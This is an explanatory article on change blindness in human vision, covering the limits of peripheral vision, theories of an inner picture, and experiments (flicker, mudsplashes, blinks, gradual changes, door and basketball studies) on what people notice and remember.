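# Change blindness and the idea that the world serves as its own outside memory

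## The eye's limits and the idea of an inner picture

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in a scene that is easy to see once someone points it out. A person studying a photograph of a street may miss a car vanishing from it if a blink, a jump of the eyes or a momentary blank screen hides the flicker that the change would otherwise cause. Psychologists had come across such failures from the 1950s on, and experiments with flickering photographs made them famous in the 1990s. Some psychologists and philosophers concluded that the brain keeps no detailed picture of what lies in front of a person. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan proposed in 1992 that the brain does not need one, because the world serves as an outside memory in which the scene stays where it is and a person can look again.

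The proposal was a reply to an older theory that seeing means building up a picture in the head. That theory tried to explain why we seem to see the world better than the limits of our eyes should allow.

### What the eye delivers

Sharp vision depends on the fovea, a spot at the centre of the retina where the cones (the receptor cells for colour and daylight detail) are most densely packed. The fovea covers only a few degrees of the visual field, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Precision drops even within the fovea. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, cite measurements in which the precision of judging position falls to half its peak only one degree from the centre and keeps falling steeply until about 15 degrees, where the decline slows. Colour perception also worsens away from the centre, and O'Regan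 and Noë suggest a simple test of this. One person looks straight ahead while another brings in four or five coloured pencils from the side, stopping a few degrees short of the point of gaze. The first person cannot reliably tell the order of the colours.

Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, describe vision away from the centre as closer to the perception of texture than to a simple blurring of central vision. The general character of a region comes through, but the shapes and positions of single objects get lost. An object that a person could recognise on its own becomes unrecognisable when others stand close to it, an effect called crowding. Each eye also has a blind spot, five to seven degrees wide, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Three or four times a second, the eyes make a saccade, a fast jump from one point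 of gaze to the next. This drags the image across the retina, and vision is much impaired during the jump.

People notice almost none of this, and the scene seems uniform, detailed and still. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) gives the examples of a page of text, which does not look badly blurred away from the word being read, and the sea, whose waves do not seem to peter out towards the edge of view.

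In *What is visible across the visual field?*, Haun (2021) ran photographs of natural scenes through a model of human contrast and colour sensitivity. He found no large difference in kind between centre and periphery in how colourful or sharp the modelled scene was, apart from the coarser scale further out. If the model is right, no special mechanism is needed to explain why the edge of view looks colourful. Fine detail, which the periphery does not supply, and the movement of the eyes would still need explaining. Binda and Morrone (2018) separated the question of why people do not see the image sweep past during a saccade from the question of how they get a stable scene out of a series of snapshots. They judged the matter far from solved. The inner picture was meant to solve the second problem.

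### The inner picture

The best-known account of vision as reconstruction is the neuroscientist David Marr's. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) wrote that to see is "to know what is where by looking", and that a brain that knows this must somehow represent it. In *Visual Information Processing*, he set out three stages. The brain first forms a "primal sketch", which marks where light intensity changes in the image. From this it derives a "2½-D sketch", which gives the depth and slant of visible surfaces relative to the viewer, and then a three-dimensional model of the shapes themselves.

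A representation here means an inner state that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for it. Marr illustrates the idea with the number thirty-seven, which is written 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The content, the number itself, is the same in each case, but the carriers, the marks that represent it, differ. A carrier's properties do not pass to the content, so thirty-seven is not a larger number in binary just because it takes more digits to write. The carrier still matters because each one makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. For example, a reader can see at a glance whether a number is a power of two when it is written in binary, but not when it is written in decimal.

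Marr's stages concern what the brain can get out of an image, but leave open what happens to the results when the eyes move on. Other theorists added a panoramic store to fill this gap. In this account, the eye takes in a snapshot during each fixation, the pause between saccades. The brain pastes the snapshot into a larger picture that stays fixed relative to the world, using an internal signal of where the eyes are pointing to position it. Rensink (2002), in *Change Detection*, calls this store the visual buffer and cites a version of it from 1985. The store would explain how the picture could hold still while the eyes moved and fill up with foveal detail as they travelled.

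Marr argued against this buffer in *Vision*, though he is sometimes thought to have defended it. He objected that any store that had already corrected for eye movements would need foveal resolution everywhere, which would waste memory. He added that such a store would contradict experience, since people would then be able to build up an impression of the world as detailed at the edges as at the centre of gaze. Yet the buffer was supposed to explain an impression of roughly that kind, so people who study vision disagree even about how the scene seems.

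Marr and the buffer theorists share a pattern of reasoning that *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, 2000) calls reconstructionist. They compare the meagre input with the rich experience, then assume that the brain builds something to match the experience. Noë and colleagues object that this confuses what is represented with the brain activity that represents it. When the eyes move, the activity that represents a cup shifts to another place on the brain's visual maps, and theorists looked for a mechanism to cancel the shift. But the activity's place on the map need not encode the cup's place in the room. If it does not, the shift does not represent the cup as moving, just as having two retinal images does not represent the world as containing two cups. Similarly, noticing no gap at the blind spot does not prove that the brain fills it in.

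The objection shows only that we can't infer an inner picture from how things seem. There might still be one, and Noë and colleagues treat whether there is as a question for experiment. Experimenters had already been studying that question for about two decades when change blindness became famous.

### Where the eyes are pointing

A panoramic buffer needs an accurate eye-position signal. The brain certainly has some information of this kind. After looking at a strong light, a person in total darkness sees an after-image that seems to move when the eyes move, although it stays on the same patch of retina. But the measurements that O'Regan and Noë collect show that the signal is poor. It begins to change as much as 200 milliseconds before the eye does, and it becomes accurate only about a second after the eye has landed. The eye makes three or four saccades a second, so it moves again long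 before the signal has settled, and a brain that relied on the signal would put nearly every snapshot in the wrong place.

That verdict now looks too strong. Stocks and Hamker (2025), in *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals*, start from two sets of recordings in monkeys that seemed to contradict each other. One team selected single neurons in a parietal area involved in eye movements and found that they registered the new eye position well after the saccade. The other team pooled the activity of many neurons and found that the signal began to change before the eye moved. They also reported that eye position could be accurately recovered from the pooled activity.

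Stocks and Hamker simulated a network with two inputs. The first was a copy of the command to move the eyes, which built up over the 50 milliseconds before the saccade and then died away. The second was the felt position of the eyes, which reached the network with delays of 120 to 250 milliseconds. Neither input tracks the eye on its own, but a simple weighted sum over the simulated neurons, which combined the early and late signals, followed it closely through a jump of 20 degrees. The simulation removes the grounds for saying that the brain could not use eye position to line up pictures, though it does not show that the brain does so. The case against the buffer therefore has to rest on whether the brain actually combines glimpses.

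### Do successive glimpses add up?

In 1979 the psychologists George McConkie and David Zola had college students read a passage printed in AlTeRnAtInG cApItAlS while a device tracked their eyes. During certain saccades the computer switched the case of every letter. If readers were overlaying the image from one fixation on the image from the next, the letter shapes would have clashed along the whole line. The students did not notice the switch, and their eye movements went on as before. The eye movements are the stronger evidence, because a clash that the brain registered without the reader's knowledge might still have disturbed them. The readers presumably carried over the identity of the letters and not their shapes. Text is a special case, though, because a practised reader has little reason to retain the shapes.

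Three years later, *Integrating visual information from successive fixations* (Jonides, Irwin and Yantis, 1982) reported the opposite result. People saw 12 dots before a saccade and another 12 after it. Together, the two sets filled all but one of the 25 positions in a square grid, and the task was to say which position was empty. Anyone who remembered only the second set would have to guess among 13 positions. People did better after a real saccade than in a control condition where their eyes stayed still and the display imitated the shift. Jonides and colleagues concluded that the brain aligns successive glimpses and sums them into one memory image.

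The summing had taken place on the screen, where the phosphor kept glowing after the computer had switched the dots off, so the first set was still faintly there when the eyes arrived. The team itself helped to uncover the mistake. Stewart and colleagues report that once the fault was removed, people could not find the missing dot or fuse lines across a saccade. David Irwin, one of the original three, later reviewed the field in 1991 and 1992. According to O'Regan and Noë's summary of those reviews, fusion across saccades does not occur, or occurs at most in a very small zone around the point that the eyes are aiming for.

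Experiments with pictures of ordinary objects had the same result as those with letters and dots. In *Transsaccadic Memory and Integration During Real-World Object Perception* (1997), participants saw some of an object's contours in one fixation and the complementary contours in the next. They detected the change inconsistently at best, and it did not affect how well they identified the object.

In the one exception on record, a more recent experiment described by Stewart and colleagues, people did see a composite of a vertical bar shown before the saccade and horizontal bars shown after it. A later study repeated the result. The effect occurred only when the second image was faint and the task did not require exact alignment. A panoramic picture would need full-strength images that were exactly aligned, so the exception offers little support for the buffer.

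Even perfect fusion of the eye's successive glimpses would provide too little detail for a full inner picture. Beatson and colleagues report that people making a peanut butter sandwich look almost exclusively at the jar, the knife, the bread and their own hands, so most of the kitchen never falls on the fovea. The impression of a detailed room also arises almost at once, long before the eyes could have collected the detail piece by piece.

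### What survives a saccade

Some visual information does carry over from one glance to the next. People name an object faster once their eyes reach it if they have already seen it out of the corner of the eye. Working out what kind of information carries over requires distinguishing three kinds of visual memory. Iconic memory is a large store that lasts a fraction of a second after a display disappears, about 300 milliseconds according to Rensink. Visual working memory holds a few items, usually about four, for the seconds in which a person is using them. Long-term visual memory retains what things looked like for minutes or years, after attention has gone elsewhere.

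The buffer would have needed the capacity of iconic memory and a much longer life. The experiments found something far more like visual short-term memory, which holds three or four objects in abstract form and is tied to the objects more than to their exact places. Within that limit, the brain seems to use the earlier glimpse rather well. *Transsaccadic integration relies on a limited memory resource* reports that the brain combines what it took in before the saccade with what it takes in afterwards, weighting each by its precision. Under the standard rule, where precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate, a second look three times as precise as the first would get three quarters of the weight. This is a good way to improve an estimate of one object's colour or tilt, but not to assemble a panorama.

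None of these experiments measured long-term visual memory. A brain that cannot overlay two snapshots might still learn a great deal about a room over a few dozen fixations and store what it learns in some form other than a picture.

### Storage and experience

The experiments cast doubt on a detailed inner model, meaning a *lasting* inner representation of most of the visible scene in fine detail. They do not show that the brain lacks detail at every moment. Rensink points out that early vision does produce a detailed representation of the incoming light, arranged as it is on the retina, but the next fixation overwrites it.

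Concluding from this that people see much less than they think requires a separate argument. The content of an experience is what it presents to the person who has it, for example a red cup on the left. Cognitive access is the ability to use information to report, reason and control action. Experiments measure access when someone names the empty position in the grid, or fails to mention that the letters have changed. Noë and colleagues allow that the visual system might produce detailed representations that never become available to memory or speech, in which case a failure to report a detail would be weak evidence that it was not stored. Rensink adds in a footnote that the short-lived detail of early vision might contribute to what people experience, as a dense array of simple features, even though they would not see it change.

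According to Beatson and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned that because people can get any detail they want by moving their eyes, they wrongly infer that the detail was in their experience all along.

How much of a scene the brain stores, in what form and for how long, is a separate question from how much of it a person experiences at any one moment. A person might experience a whole street in detail for a quarter of a second and retain almost none of it. Most people can also say where things are in their own kitchen while looking at something else.

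## Change blindness: how large changes go unseen

People usually notice a sudden change because it produces a transient, a brief local signal of motion or flicker, and transients draw attention. If a parked car vanishes while a person is looking at a shop window, the flicker where the car stood draws their attention, and they see that the car has gone. They do not need a detailed record of the street to notice the change, because the flicker directs them to the right place.

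The transient also carries some information about what happened. O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000) call this its "flavour" in *Picture Changes During Blinks*. An object that jumps sideways produces a different signal from one that disappears. Someone who had not noticed an object can still see it jump, because the motion signal and the object's new position are enough. If the object vanishes instead, they may know that something has gone but not what it was.

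To test what people can detect without this help, experimenters have to remove or mask the transient. They can make the change while something disturbs the whole image, set off other transients elsewhere in the scene, or make the change too slowly to produce a strong transient. Even a very short disturbance can work. Rensink points out that most of the brain's motion detectors respond only to variation within a window of about 50 to 80 milliseconds. In early experiments with arrays of letters and simple figures, people became poor at detecting changes once the gap between the old and new displays exceeded 60 to 70 milliseconds.

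### The flicker experiment

The best-known method began as an inexpensive way to imitate a saccade, a rapid eye movement. Rensink (2018), in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, recalls a 1992 conference at which John Grimes reported that people missed large changes to photographs if the changes happened while their eyes were moving. Rensink later joined a laboratory funded by the car maker Nissan, which wanted to know why drivers collide with things in front of them. The laboratory could not afford equipment to switch pictures during a saccade, so Rensink showed people a picture, a blank screen, the altered picture and another blank screen. The blank screens stood in for the blur that reaches the retina when the eyes move. He hoped people would take perhaps a second to see the change, but the first colleague to try it looked for so long that Rensink felt the hairs rise on the back of his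 neck.

For the full experiment in *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) used 48 colour photographs of real scenes. Each had an altered version in which one object or area had a different colour, had moved, or had appeared or disappeared. The original appeared twice for 240 milliseconds, with an 80-millisecond grey blank after each showing. The altered version followed in the same way, and the cycle repeated for up to a minute. The experimenters counted each version's 640-millisecond turn as one alternation.

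Ten people viewed the flickering pictures freely, knowing what kinds of change to expect. After pressing a key, they had to describe the change, so a lucky guess did not count. Five other people had already given short descriptions of the scenes. An object was of "central interest" if at least three of them mentioned it and of "marginal interest" if none did. Changes to the two kinds of object were similar in colour and brightness, and the marginal ones covered a slightly larger area on average.

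Viewers took an average of 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds, at 0.64 seconds each) to find marginal changes and 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find central ones. For some pictures, they needed more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds, to find a change that was obvious once they had seen it. In one photograph, they took 16.2 alternations to notice that a railing behind some people had shifted by three degrees. In another, they took only 4.0 alternations to notice that a helicopter had moved about as far.

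When the experimenters removed the blanks, people needed only 1.4 alternations, or 0.9 seconds, to see the change, and the time no longer depended on whether the change was central or marginal. This fits the idea that a transient normally draws people straight to a change, however dull the object, and that without one they have to search, starting with whatever interests them.

Rensink and colleagues tested two other plausible explanations. The first was that people did not have enough time to take in each picture. Earlier work suggested that a picture takes about 400 milliseconds to settle in memory, and these pictures appeared for only 240 at a time. They therefore filled in the blank between the two showings of the same picture, so that it stayed on for 560 milliseconds (240 + 80 + 240), and kept the 80-millisecond blank before the switch. The change still came every 640 milliseconds.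 People found marginal changes slightly sooner, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The other explanation was that the flicker made the objects hard to see. In a further experiment, a word or two before each trial named part of the scene. When the words always named the part that changed, people found both central and marginal changes much faster, and the difference between the two was no longer significant. If the flicker had made the objects hard to see, they would have stayed hard to see even when people knew which one to watch. The result also makes it unlikely that people had found the central objects sooner just because they were bright or colourful.

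Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see an object change only when they are giving it focused attention. Without a transient to guide them, they have to check the scene a few items at a time, which explains the long searches. Later experiments with simpler displays found that people can monitor about four items for change. In some trials the cue words named the wrong object, which slowed people down slightly but not significantly. Rensink and colleagues took this to mean that having attended to an object earlier does not help, and that people must be attending to it, or still holding it in a small durable memory, when it changes. A cue with no reliable effect is weak support for this broader conclusion.

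The paper's reviewers disliked it, Rensink recalls, for opposite reasons: some thought the result was obvious, and others thought it was impossible.

### Changes during saccades and blinks

During a saccade, signals of change come from the whole image at once, so no single spot stands out. *Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) describes experiments by Grimes in which people studied photographs for a memory test, knowing that the pictures might change. They missed nearly 70% of the changes that happened during saccades. They failed to notice when two men swapped hats of different colours, and only half noticed when two people swapped heads.

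No one repeated the experiment for more than two decades. In *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades* (2022), Odegaard, Lee and colleagues reported an attempt with 42 participants in Florida and Hong Kong and 100 new pictures, half of which changed. People again missed changes, and how often depended on the size of the altered area, the length of the saccade and the distance between the change and the point of gaze. *Change detection and saccades*, a fuller account of work at the same two universities, gives a miss rate of about half. This is lower than Grimes's figure, but the pictures were different, and the study found that the choice of picture matters. People noticed a change more often if it altered the meaning of the scene or put something out of place, and missed more changes when they did not look back at the altered object.

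In *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades*, viewers often failed to notice when an object vanished or rotated during a saccade, even though they had been told to memorise the scenes and watch for changes. They generally did better when they had been looking close to the object just before or just after the change.

The flicker experiment shows that disruptions other than saccades can cause change blindness, and O'Regan and colleagues found the same effect with blinks. A blink lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, several times as long as a saccade, and people blink 20 to 30 times a minute. The team showed ten students the same 48 scenes and switched between the original and the altered version every time a student blinked. If the student hadn't found the change after 15 blinks or 48 seconds, the computer made it while the student's eyes were open. Students most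 often noticed central changes at the first blink. For marginal changes, the most common outcome was that students still hadn't found the change when they reached the blink or time limit.

An eye tracker recorded where the students were looking at each blink, which showed whether they missed changes only because they were looking at the wrong part of the picture. When they were looking between two and ten degrees from the change, they detected it at only about one blink in ten. They did better within one degree, but still missed it more than 40% of the time. At that distance, marginal changes were no harder to detect than central ones, perhaps because an object becomes temporarily interesting to someone who has chosen to look at it.

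The 40% figure is for blinks, not whole trials, so a student who missed a change at one blink might have caught it at the next. The team also discarded 64 of its 480 records, mostly because the tracker had registered a false blink or the eye had moved too far during a real one. Even so, students missed changes that they were actively looking for and that fell in the sharpest part of their vision. O'Regan and colleagues suggest that people attend only to particular aspects of what they are looking at. Someone looking straight at a man's jacket might be attending to his gesture and miss a change in the jacket's colour.

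### Interruptions that leave the change in view

Blanks, blinks and saccades all disturb the image at the place where the change happens. Perhaps they hide the change by interrupting the processing of that part of the picture, and attention has little to do with it.

O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1996), in *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible*, tested this by leaving the changing object uncovered. A prominent object in a photograph changed every 6.2 seconds. At the moment of each change, six small ovals or squares appeared elsewhere on the picture for 80 milliseconds, like mud hitting a windscreen. People saw the change immediately without the splashes, but with them they needed several repetitions and sometimes far more. People who know where the change will happen can see it despite the splashes, so its transient is still visible. But the six splashes produce transients too, and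 attention often goes to one of those instead.

The effect was weaker than with flicker, according to Simons and Levin. This may be because covering the picture itself makes changes harder to notice, or because six splashes distract people less than a flash of the whole screen. Either way, a disturbance can make people miss a change without hiding anything. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999), in *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'*, point out that a driver could miss a dangerous event in full view because of a small, apparently harmless disturbance at the same moment.

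### Changes to the thing people are watching

In all these experiments, people might have missed the change because they were attending to something else. Other experimenters changed the thing people were using or following.

Simons and Levin describe a task in which people used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. During some of the saccades people made between the model and their copy, the experimenters changed the colour of a block in the model. People rarely noticed, although they had to consult the model to do the task. In another experiment, people saw five objects for two seconds, then a brief blank, then five objects again, and had to say whether anything had changed. They missed changes in which a new object replaced an old one or two objects swapped places. In a pilot study with an eye tracker, people usually looked at all five objects, so failing to look at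 an object is unlikely to explain the misses.

The task still required people to divide their attention among several objects. Simons and Levin therefore made short films with a single actor doing something simple, such as getting up from a chair to answer a telephone. At a cut between camera angles, a different actor took over and finished the action. Of the viewers, 67% did not notice the switch. They could describe the action accurately, and some could describe features of one or both actors. Viewers told to look for changes had little trouble telling which films contained a switch, so the two actors did not look too alike to tell apart.

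Simons and Levin then tried the same thing in person. An experimenter stopped someone to ask for directions. While they were talking, two other people carried a door between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. The two experimenters differed in height, build, haircut, voice and clothes. Only half of the people giving directions noticed the switch. Simons and Levin first reported this result in their 1997 review and published the full study the next year.

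The people who noticed were students about the same age as the experimenters, and those who did not were older. Simons and Levin suspected that the older people had registered no more than "some student asking for directions". They repeated the switch with both experimenters dressed as construction workers, so that students would see them as part of a different group. Fewer than half of the students noticed. The result fits their suspicion, but they did not directly measure which features anyone had taken in.

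Inattentional blindness is a different failure, in which people attending to one thing do not notice an unexpected object in plain view. For example, pilots in a flight simulator landed straight through an aircraft parked on the runway.

Simons and Levin concluded that attention is necessary for detecting a change but not sufficient. Whether the film and door experiments show that it is insufficient depends on what counts as attending. People who watched the film followed the actor's movements, but they may not have attended to the features that distinguished the two actors. If detecting a change requires attention to the feature that changes, they may have lacked the attention they needed. But this reply becomes circular if every missed change is taken as proof that attention was on some other feature, because then no experiment could show attention to be insufficient. The flicker experiment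 is less open to this objection, because the experimenters had independent evidence of where attention was likely to go, from five people's descriptions of the scenes and from the words that named an object. The film and door experiments had no comparable evidence for hair, height or voice.

Rensink's earlier review usefully separates seeing a change happen from noticing that something has changed. In the flicker experiment, people who attend to the right object see it jump or vanish. In the door experiment, nobody could see the switch happen, so noticing it meant comparing the man now present with a memory of the previous one. The evidence that attention is necessary comes mainly from studies of seeing changes happen, while the evidence that it is insufficient comes mainly from studies of noticing them afterwards. There may also be a weaker kind of detection. Rensink reports that people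 can sometimes sense that something is changing without a conscious picture of what it is. Other researchers doubted this at first, but he thinks later work has tended to support it.

### Changes too slow to catch the eye

If people miss changes only because something interrupts their view or distracts them, they should notice a change that happens in full view in an otherwise still picture. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested this in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* by fading one photograph into another over 12 seconds. In one experiment an object appeared or disappeared, and in another something changed colour. The participants knew each scene would contain a change and were searching for it. A comparison group saw the original picture for just over 11 seconds, then a blank for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. Others saw the pictures switch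 instantly, and a last group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what would change.

| Percentage located | Instant switch | After a blank | Gradual change | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97 | 57 | 64 | 16 |
| Colour changes | 92 | 41 | 31 | 20 |

Having the whole change in view for 12 seconds did little to help people notice it. With objects, people did slightly better when the change was gradual, but the difference was not statistically significant. With colours, they did slightly better with the blank, a difference that only just reached significance. Objects and colours may differ partly because a half-faded object is transparent and looks odd, while every shade between two colours looks normal. Simons and colleagues also suggest that people who expected a blank tried to memorise the picture, whereas people who watched a gradual change trusted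 it to catch their eye. One woman in a pilot study worked this out for herself, so she studied each picture at the start and then shut her eyes until the end.

These changes were visible to anyone who attended to the right spot, so the results still fit the idea that attention is necessary. But they show that change blindness doesn't require an interruption, and they raise a new problem about comparison. When a blank separates two pictures, people may fail to compare them, but a slow change has no obvious before and after to compare.

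In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) asked what people had in memory by the end of a slow change. Each participant watched one 20-second video in which a large central area of the scene, such as the floor of a room, gradually changed colour over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. Three quick changes elsewhere made it clear that the scene was not fixed. In the main experiment, 96.6% of 417 participants did not notice the slow change. Seven people described it, and the researchers excluded another seven whose answers were ambiguous.

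As soon as the video ended, a cover hid the scene and a spoken word named the area. A comparison picture then appeared, and participants said whether the area looked the same as it had just before the cover. Some participants saw a plain grey cover, which leaves short-lived visual memory largely intact. They accepted the final colour more often than the initial one. Others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts that memory. They accepted the initial and final colours equally often, and a colour from halfway through the change at least as often, but they accepted a colour from another part of the colour wheel less often.

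Frey and colleagues infer that there were two memory traces, one precise and recent but easily wiped out, and the other longer-lasting but too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. On this account, comparing memories would not have revealed the change, because neither trace was both precise enough and old enough. However, the evidence for a difference between the grey cover and the cartoon is mixed. A direct statistical comparison of the two patterns of answers was significant in a first experiment with 205 people, but not in the larger one.

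Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, propose that the colour people see is biased towards the recent past. Serial dependence is the tendency for what people have just seen to pull their perception of similar things towards it. If a sofa slowly changes colour but always looks a little more like it did a few seconds ago than it should, each moment will resemble the one before and the change will be hard to notice.

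Frey and Whitney showed each participant a cartoon sofa whose hue drifted for a random time of up to 40 seconds, and then asked for its colour. Each person answered only once, after a different length of drift, so the combined answers traced how the sofa's apparent colour changed over time. In the first online experiment, with 197 usable participants, the chosen hue shifted only about 0.68 degrees on the colour wheel for every degree the sofa's hue had shifted. The error grew as the sofa drifted further from its starting colour, whereas a fixed delay in perception should have kept the error roughly constant. Answers were also biased towards the starting colour, though apparently less strongly, among 12 people in a laboratory who did many trials and knew that the colour could change.

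In a second online experiment, the sofa was still on the screen when the question appeared, yet people who had watched for the full 40 seconds tended to choose the colour it had been about 27 seconds earlier. When asked directly whether they had noticed the sofa changing colour, 78.3% of the 198 participants said no. This rate of blindness was lower than in the 2024 experiments, perhaps partly because the question was more pointed and the colour drifted for longer.

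The answers of people who noticed nothing hardly depended on how far the colour had drifted. That would also happen if they had registered the sofa's colour at the start and never updated it. To separate a bias in perception from a habit of repeating the first colour, Frey and Whitney ran a version in which the sofa turned into a boat of the same hue just as the question appeared. Serial dependence is weaker between different kinds of object, so the bias should shrink, and the average error did fall, from about 18 degrees to about 6. This shows that the bias was tied to the sofa and did not affect every judgement of colour. It is weaker evidence about how the bias arises, because Frey and Whitney suggest that the boat's sudden appearance may have prompted people to reassess the colour.

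Frey and Whitney also think attention may make slow change blindness worse. In earlier experiments, serial dependence grew stronger the more people attended to an object, so someone who watches the sofa closely might see its colour as steadier than it is. They did not vary people's attention, however, and had no comparison group that looked away from the sofa.

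## What a missed change shows about what the brain has stored

All these experiments measured what people noticed, but many researchers used the results to judge what the brain had stored. They reasoned that if a viewer fails to notice that a railing has moved, the brain can't have kept a record of where the railing was. In 1997, Simons and Levin drew the moderate conclusion that people experience rich detail at any instant but do not use it to form a stable representation from one view to the next. Others concluded that the brain has almost no visual representations. By 2004 this idea was popular enough for a conference on consciousness to hold a session on it.

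Simons and Rensink, two of the field's leading experimenters, thought their colleagues had inferred too much from missed changes. In *Change blindness: Past, present, and future* (2005), they argue that a person could miss a change despite having a complete and detailed representation of the original scene.

### Five steps to noticing a change

To notice that a railing has moved, a person has to take in where it was, keep that information, retrieve it when the altered picture appears, compare the two positions, and report the difference. A missed change shows that at least one of these steps failed. Only a failure at the first step would mean that the brain never stored the railing's position.

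Simons and Rensink list four other possibilities that researchers would have to rule out before concluding that representations are sparse. The railing from the flicker experiment can illustrate all four.

The brain might record the railing's exact position and then lose it. The detail of early vision is short-lived, and the altered picture could have overwritten the old position before the brain compared the two. According to Simons and Rensink, no study of change blindness had ruled this out.

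The visual system might also store the railing's old position somewhere the comparison can't access. Vision uses several pathways, and those that guide movement seem to contain information that people can't use to consciously detect a change. A pathway that guides the hand might therefore retain the old position precisely even when the viewer can't say what changed.

Even if the comparison could reach the record, the record might be in the wrong format. For example, the brain might store the railing's position relative to the point of gaze, when the comparison requires its position relative to the people in front of it. Even an exact record would then be useless for noticing the change. Simons and Rensink say that to rule this out, researchers would have to show that people can see changes in anything they can see.

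Finally, the brain might have both positions of the railing in a usable form but never compare them. Comparison may be slow, so the picture switches back before the viewer gets to the railing. Or the task may not require it, as when the viewer is checking the faces of the people in front.

None of this shows that the brain stores the railing in full, and Simons and Rensink do not claim that it does. To find out what the brain has stored when a viewer misses a change, experimenters need to test memory in a way that does not depend on the viewer noticing it.

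### Memory for objects people have looked at

Hollingworth and Henderson (2002), in *Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes*, began with the possibility that people miss many changes because they never looked at the object that changed. Twelve students viewed 36 computer-generated scenes for 20 seconds each, preparing for a memory test and pressing a button if they saw an object change. After an eye tracker recorded that the student had looked at a chosen object, such as a notepad in an office, the computer changed that object during a later saccade, as the student's eyes moved to something on the other side of the scene. People attend to the place where their eyes are about to land, so the students' attention had left the notepad by the time it changed.

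The replacement was a different kind of object in some scenes and another example of the same kind in others, such as a spiral notebook for the notepad. A second experiment, with 12 new students, included objects that turned by 90 degrees. Between 5 and 30 minutes after viewing a scene, students saw the original and an altered version, with an arrow marking the object in question, and had to choose the original. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

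| | Noticed the change while viewing (%) | Chose the original later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different kind of object | 51 | 93 |
| Another example of the same kind | 26–28 | 81 |
| Same object, rotated | 29 | 82 |

When nothing had changed, students still reported a change 9% of the time in the first experiment and 4% of the time in the second. When an object changed before students had looked at it, they detected the change no more often than they falsely reported one. This supports part of the case for sparse storage, since people seem to retain little detail about objects they have not yet looked at. Most experiments on change blindness did not track eye movements, so some of the misses they recorded may have occurred because people never took in the object at all.

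On the later test, students remembered far more about the objects they had looked at than their reports of changes suggested. This shows that people can miss most changes of this kind even though ordinary viewing leaves them with enough information to detect many of them. It does not show that a student who missed the notepad changing still remembered the original, because Hollingworth and Henderson used the memory test only for scenes in which nothing had changed.

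A third experiment tested memory during viewing. After a student had looked at an object and then away, a green patch covered it, and the student chose between the original and an alternative. Students were right 87% of the time when the alternative was another example of the same kind of object and 82% when it was the same object rotated. They did just as well when they had made at least nine fixations elsewhere since last looking at the object. By then, newer items should have replaced it in a store that holds only three or four.

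Hollingworth and Henderson think it unlikely that the students remembered descriptions in words, such as "yellow notepad, long side parallel to the table edge". The students did not know which object or which of its features would be tested, so they would have needed a detailed description of nearly everything in the scene, and they had looked at each object for only about 0.7 seconds.

Earlier research had shown that people remember pictures well. Hollingworth and Henderson cite a 1970 experiment by Lionel Standing and two colleagues, who showed people 2,560 pictures and tested them on 280. Given a choice of two pictures, people picked the one they had seen about 90% of the time. In another test, half an hour after viewing, they correctly judged 86% of the time whether a picture was mirror-reversed. A few distinctive features may be enough to tell two pictures apart, so these figures are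 better evidence of how many pictures people can remember than of how much of each they retain. Changing a single object in an otherwise identical scene is a harder test of detail. Võ and Wolfe (2012) cite work showing that memory for objects in scenes can last for hours or days.

### What people remember after missing a change

A more direct approach is to wait until someone misses a change and then ask about the thing that changed. Simons, Chabris and colleagues (2002) did this outdoors in *Evidence for preserved representations in change blindness*. An experimenter carrying a red-and-white striped basketball stopped a pedestrian and asked the way to the gymnasium. While the pedestrian answered, a group of people walked past and took the ball. Most pedestrians did not report any change, but when the experimenter asked specifically what he or she had been carrying, most remembered a basketball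 and could describe its unusual colours. They seemed to become aware of the memory only when asked about it.

This shows that the pedestrians had taken in the ball. It does not show that they failed to compare two memories, because nobody tested what they had registered about the experimenter's empty hands. To show that, experimenters need evidence that a person had information about both the old and the new state on the same occasion.

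In 2004 psychologists at Yale, Illinois and Vanderbilt used arrays of line drawings to test whether people remember the objects involved in a change they miss. In the clearest of their experiments, 12 people saw six objects for a second, a blank for about a third of a second, and then the array again for a second, usually with one object replaced. They then tried to pick the original object from a pair that also included an object that had not appeared, and did the same for the replacement. They said whether they had noticed a change only after making both choices. When they had missed it, they picked the original 63% of the time and the replacement 76% of the time.

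Both figures are above the 50% expected from guessing, but people could score that well while remembering only one object per trial, sometimes the original and sometimes the replacement. The experimenters therefore calculated how often people could get both answers right without ever remembering both objects on the same trial. If someone either remembers an object or guesses with a 50% chance of success, the share of trials on which they remember it is twice their accuracy minus one. Someone who is right 58% of the time about originals and 70% about replacements would remember the original on 16% of trials and the replacement on 40%. If those trials never overlapped, the person would guess one answer on 56% of trials and both answers on the other 44%, and would get both right on 39% of trials (half of 56% plus a quarter of 44%).

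In the actual experiment, this limit averaged 44.5%, and people got both right on 48.5% of the trials where they had missed the change. Results in two similar experiments were also above the limit, each by a little over two percentage points. The margins are small, but the limit is deliberately generous because it assumes that people's memories were spread across trials in the way that yields the most correct pairs.

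An excess of this size could have come from a few people who half-noticed a change but reported seeing nothing. The experimenters could not rule this out, but people who were more reluctant to report changes did not get both answers right more often, and 34 of the 40 participants across the three experiments scored above their own limit. The memories were also fragile. When people first had to say whether they had noticed a change and only then answered the other questions, their accuracy for originals whose change they had missed fell to 56%.

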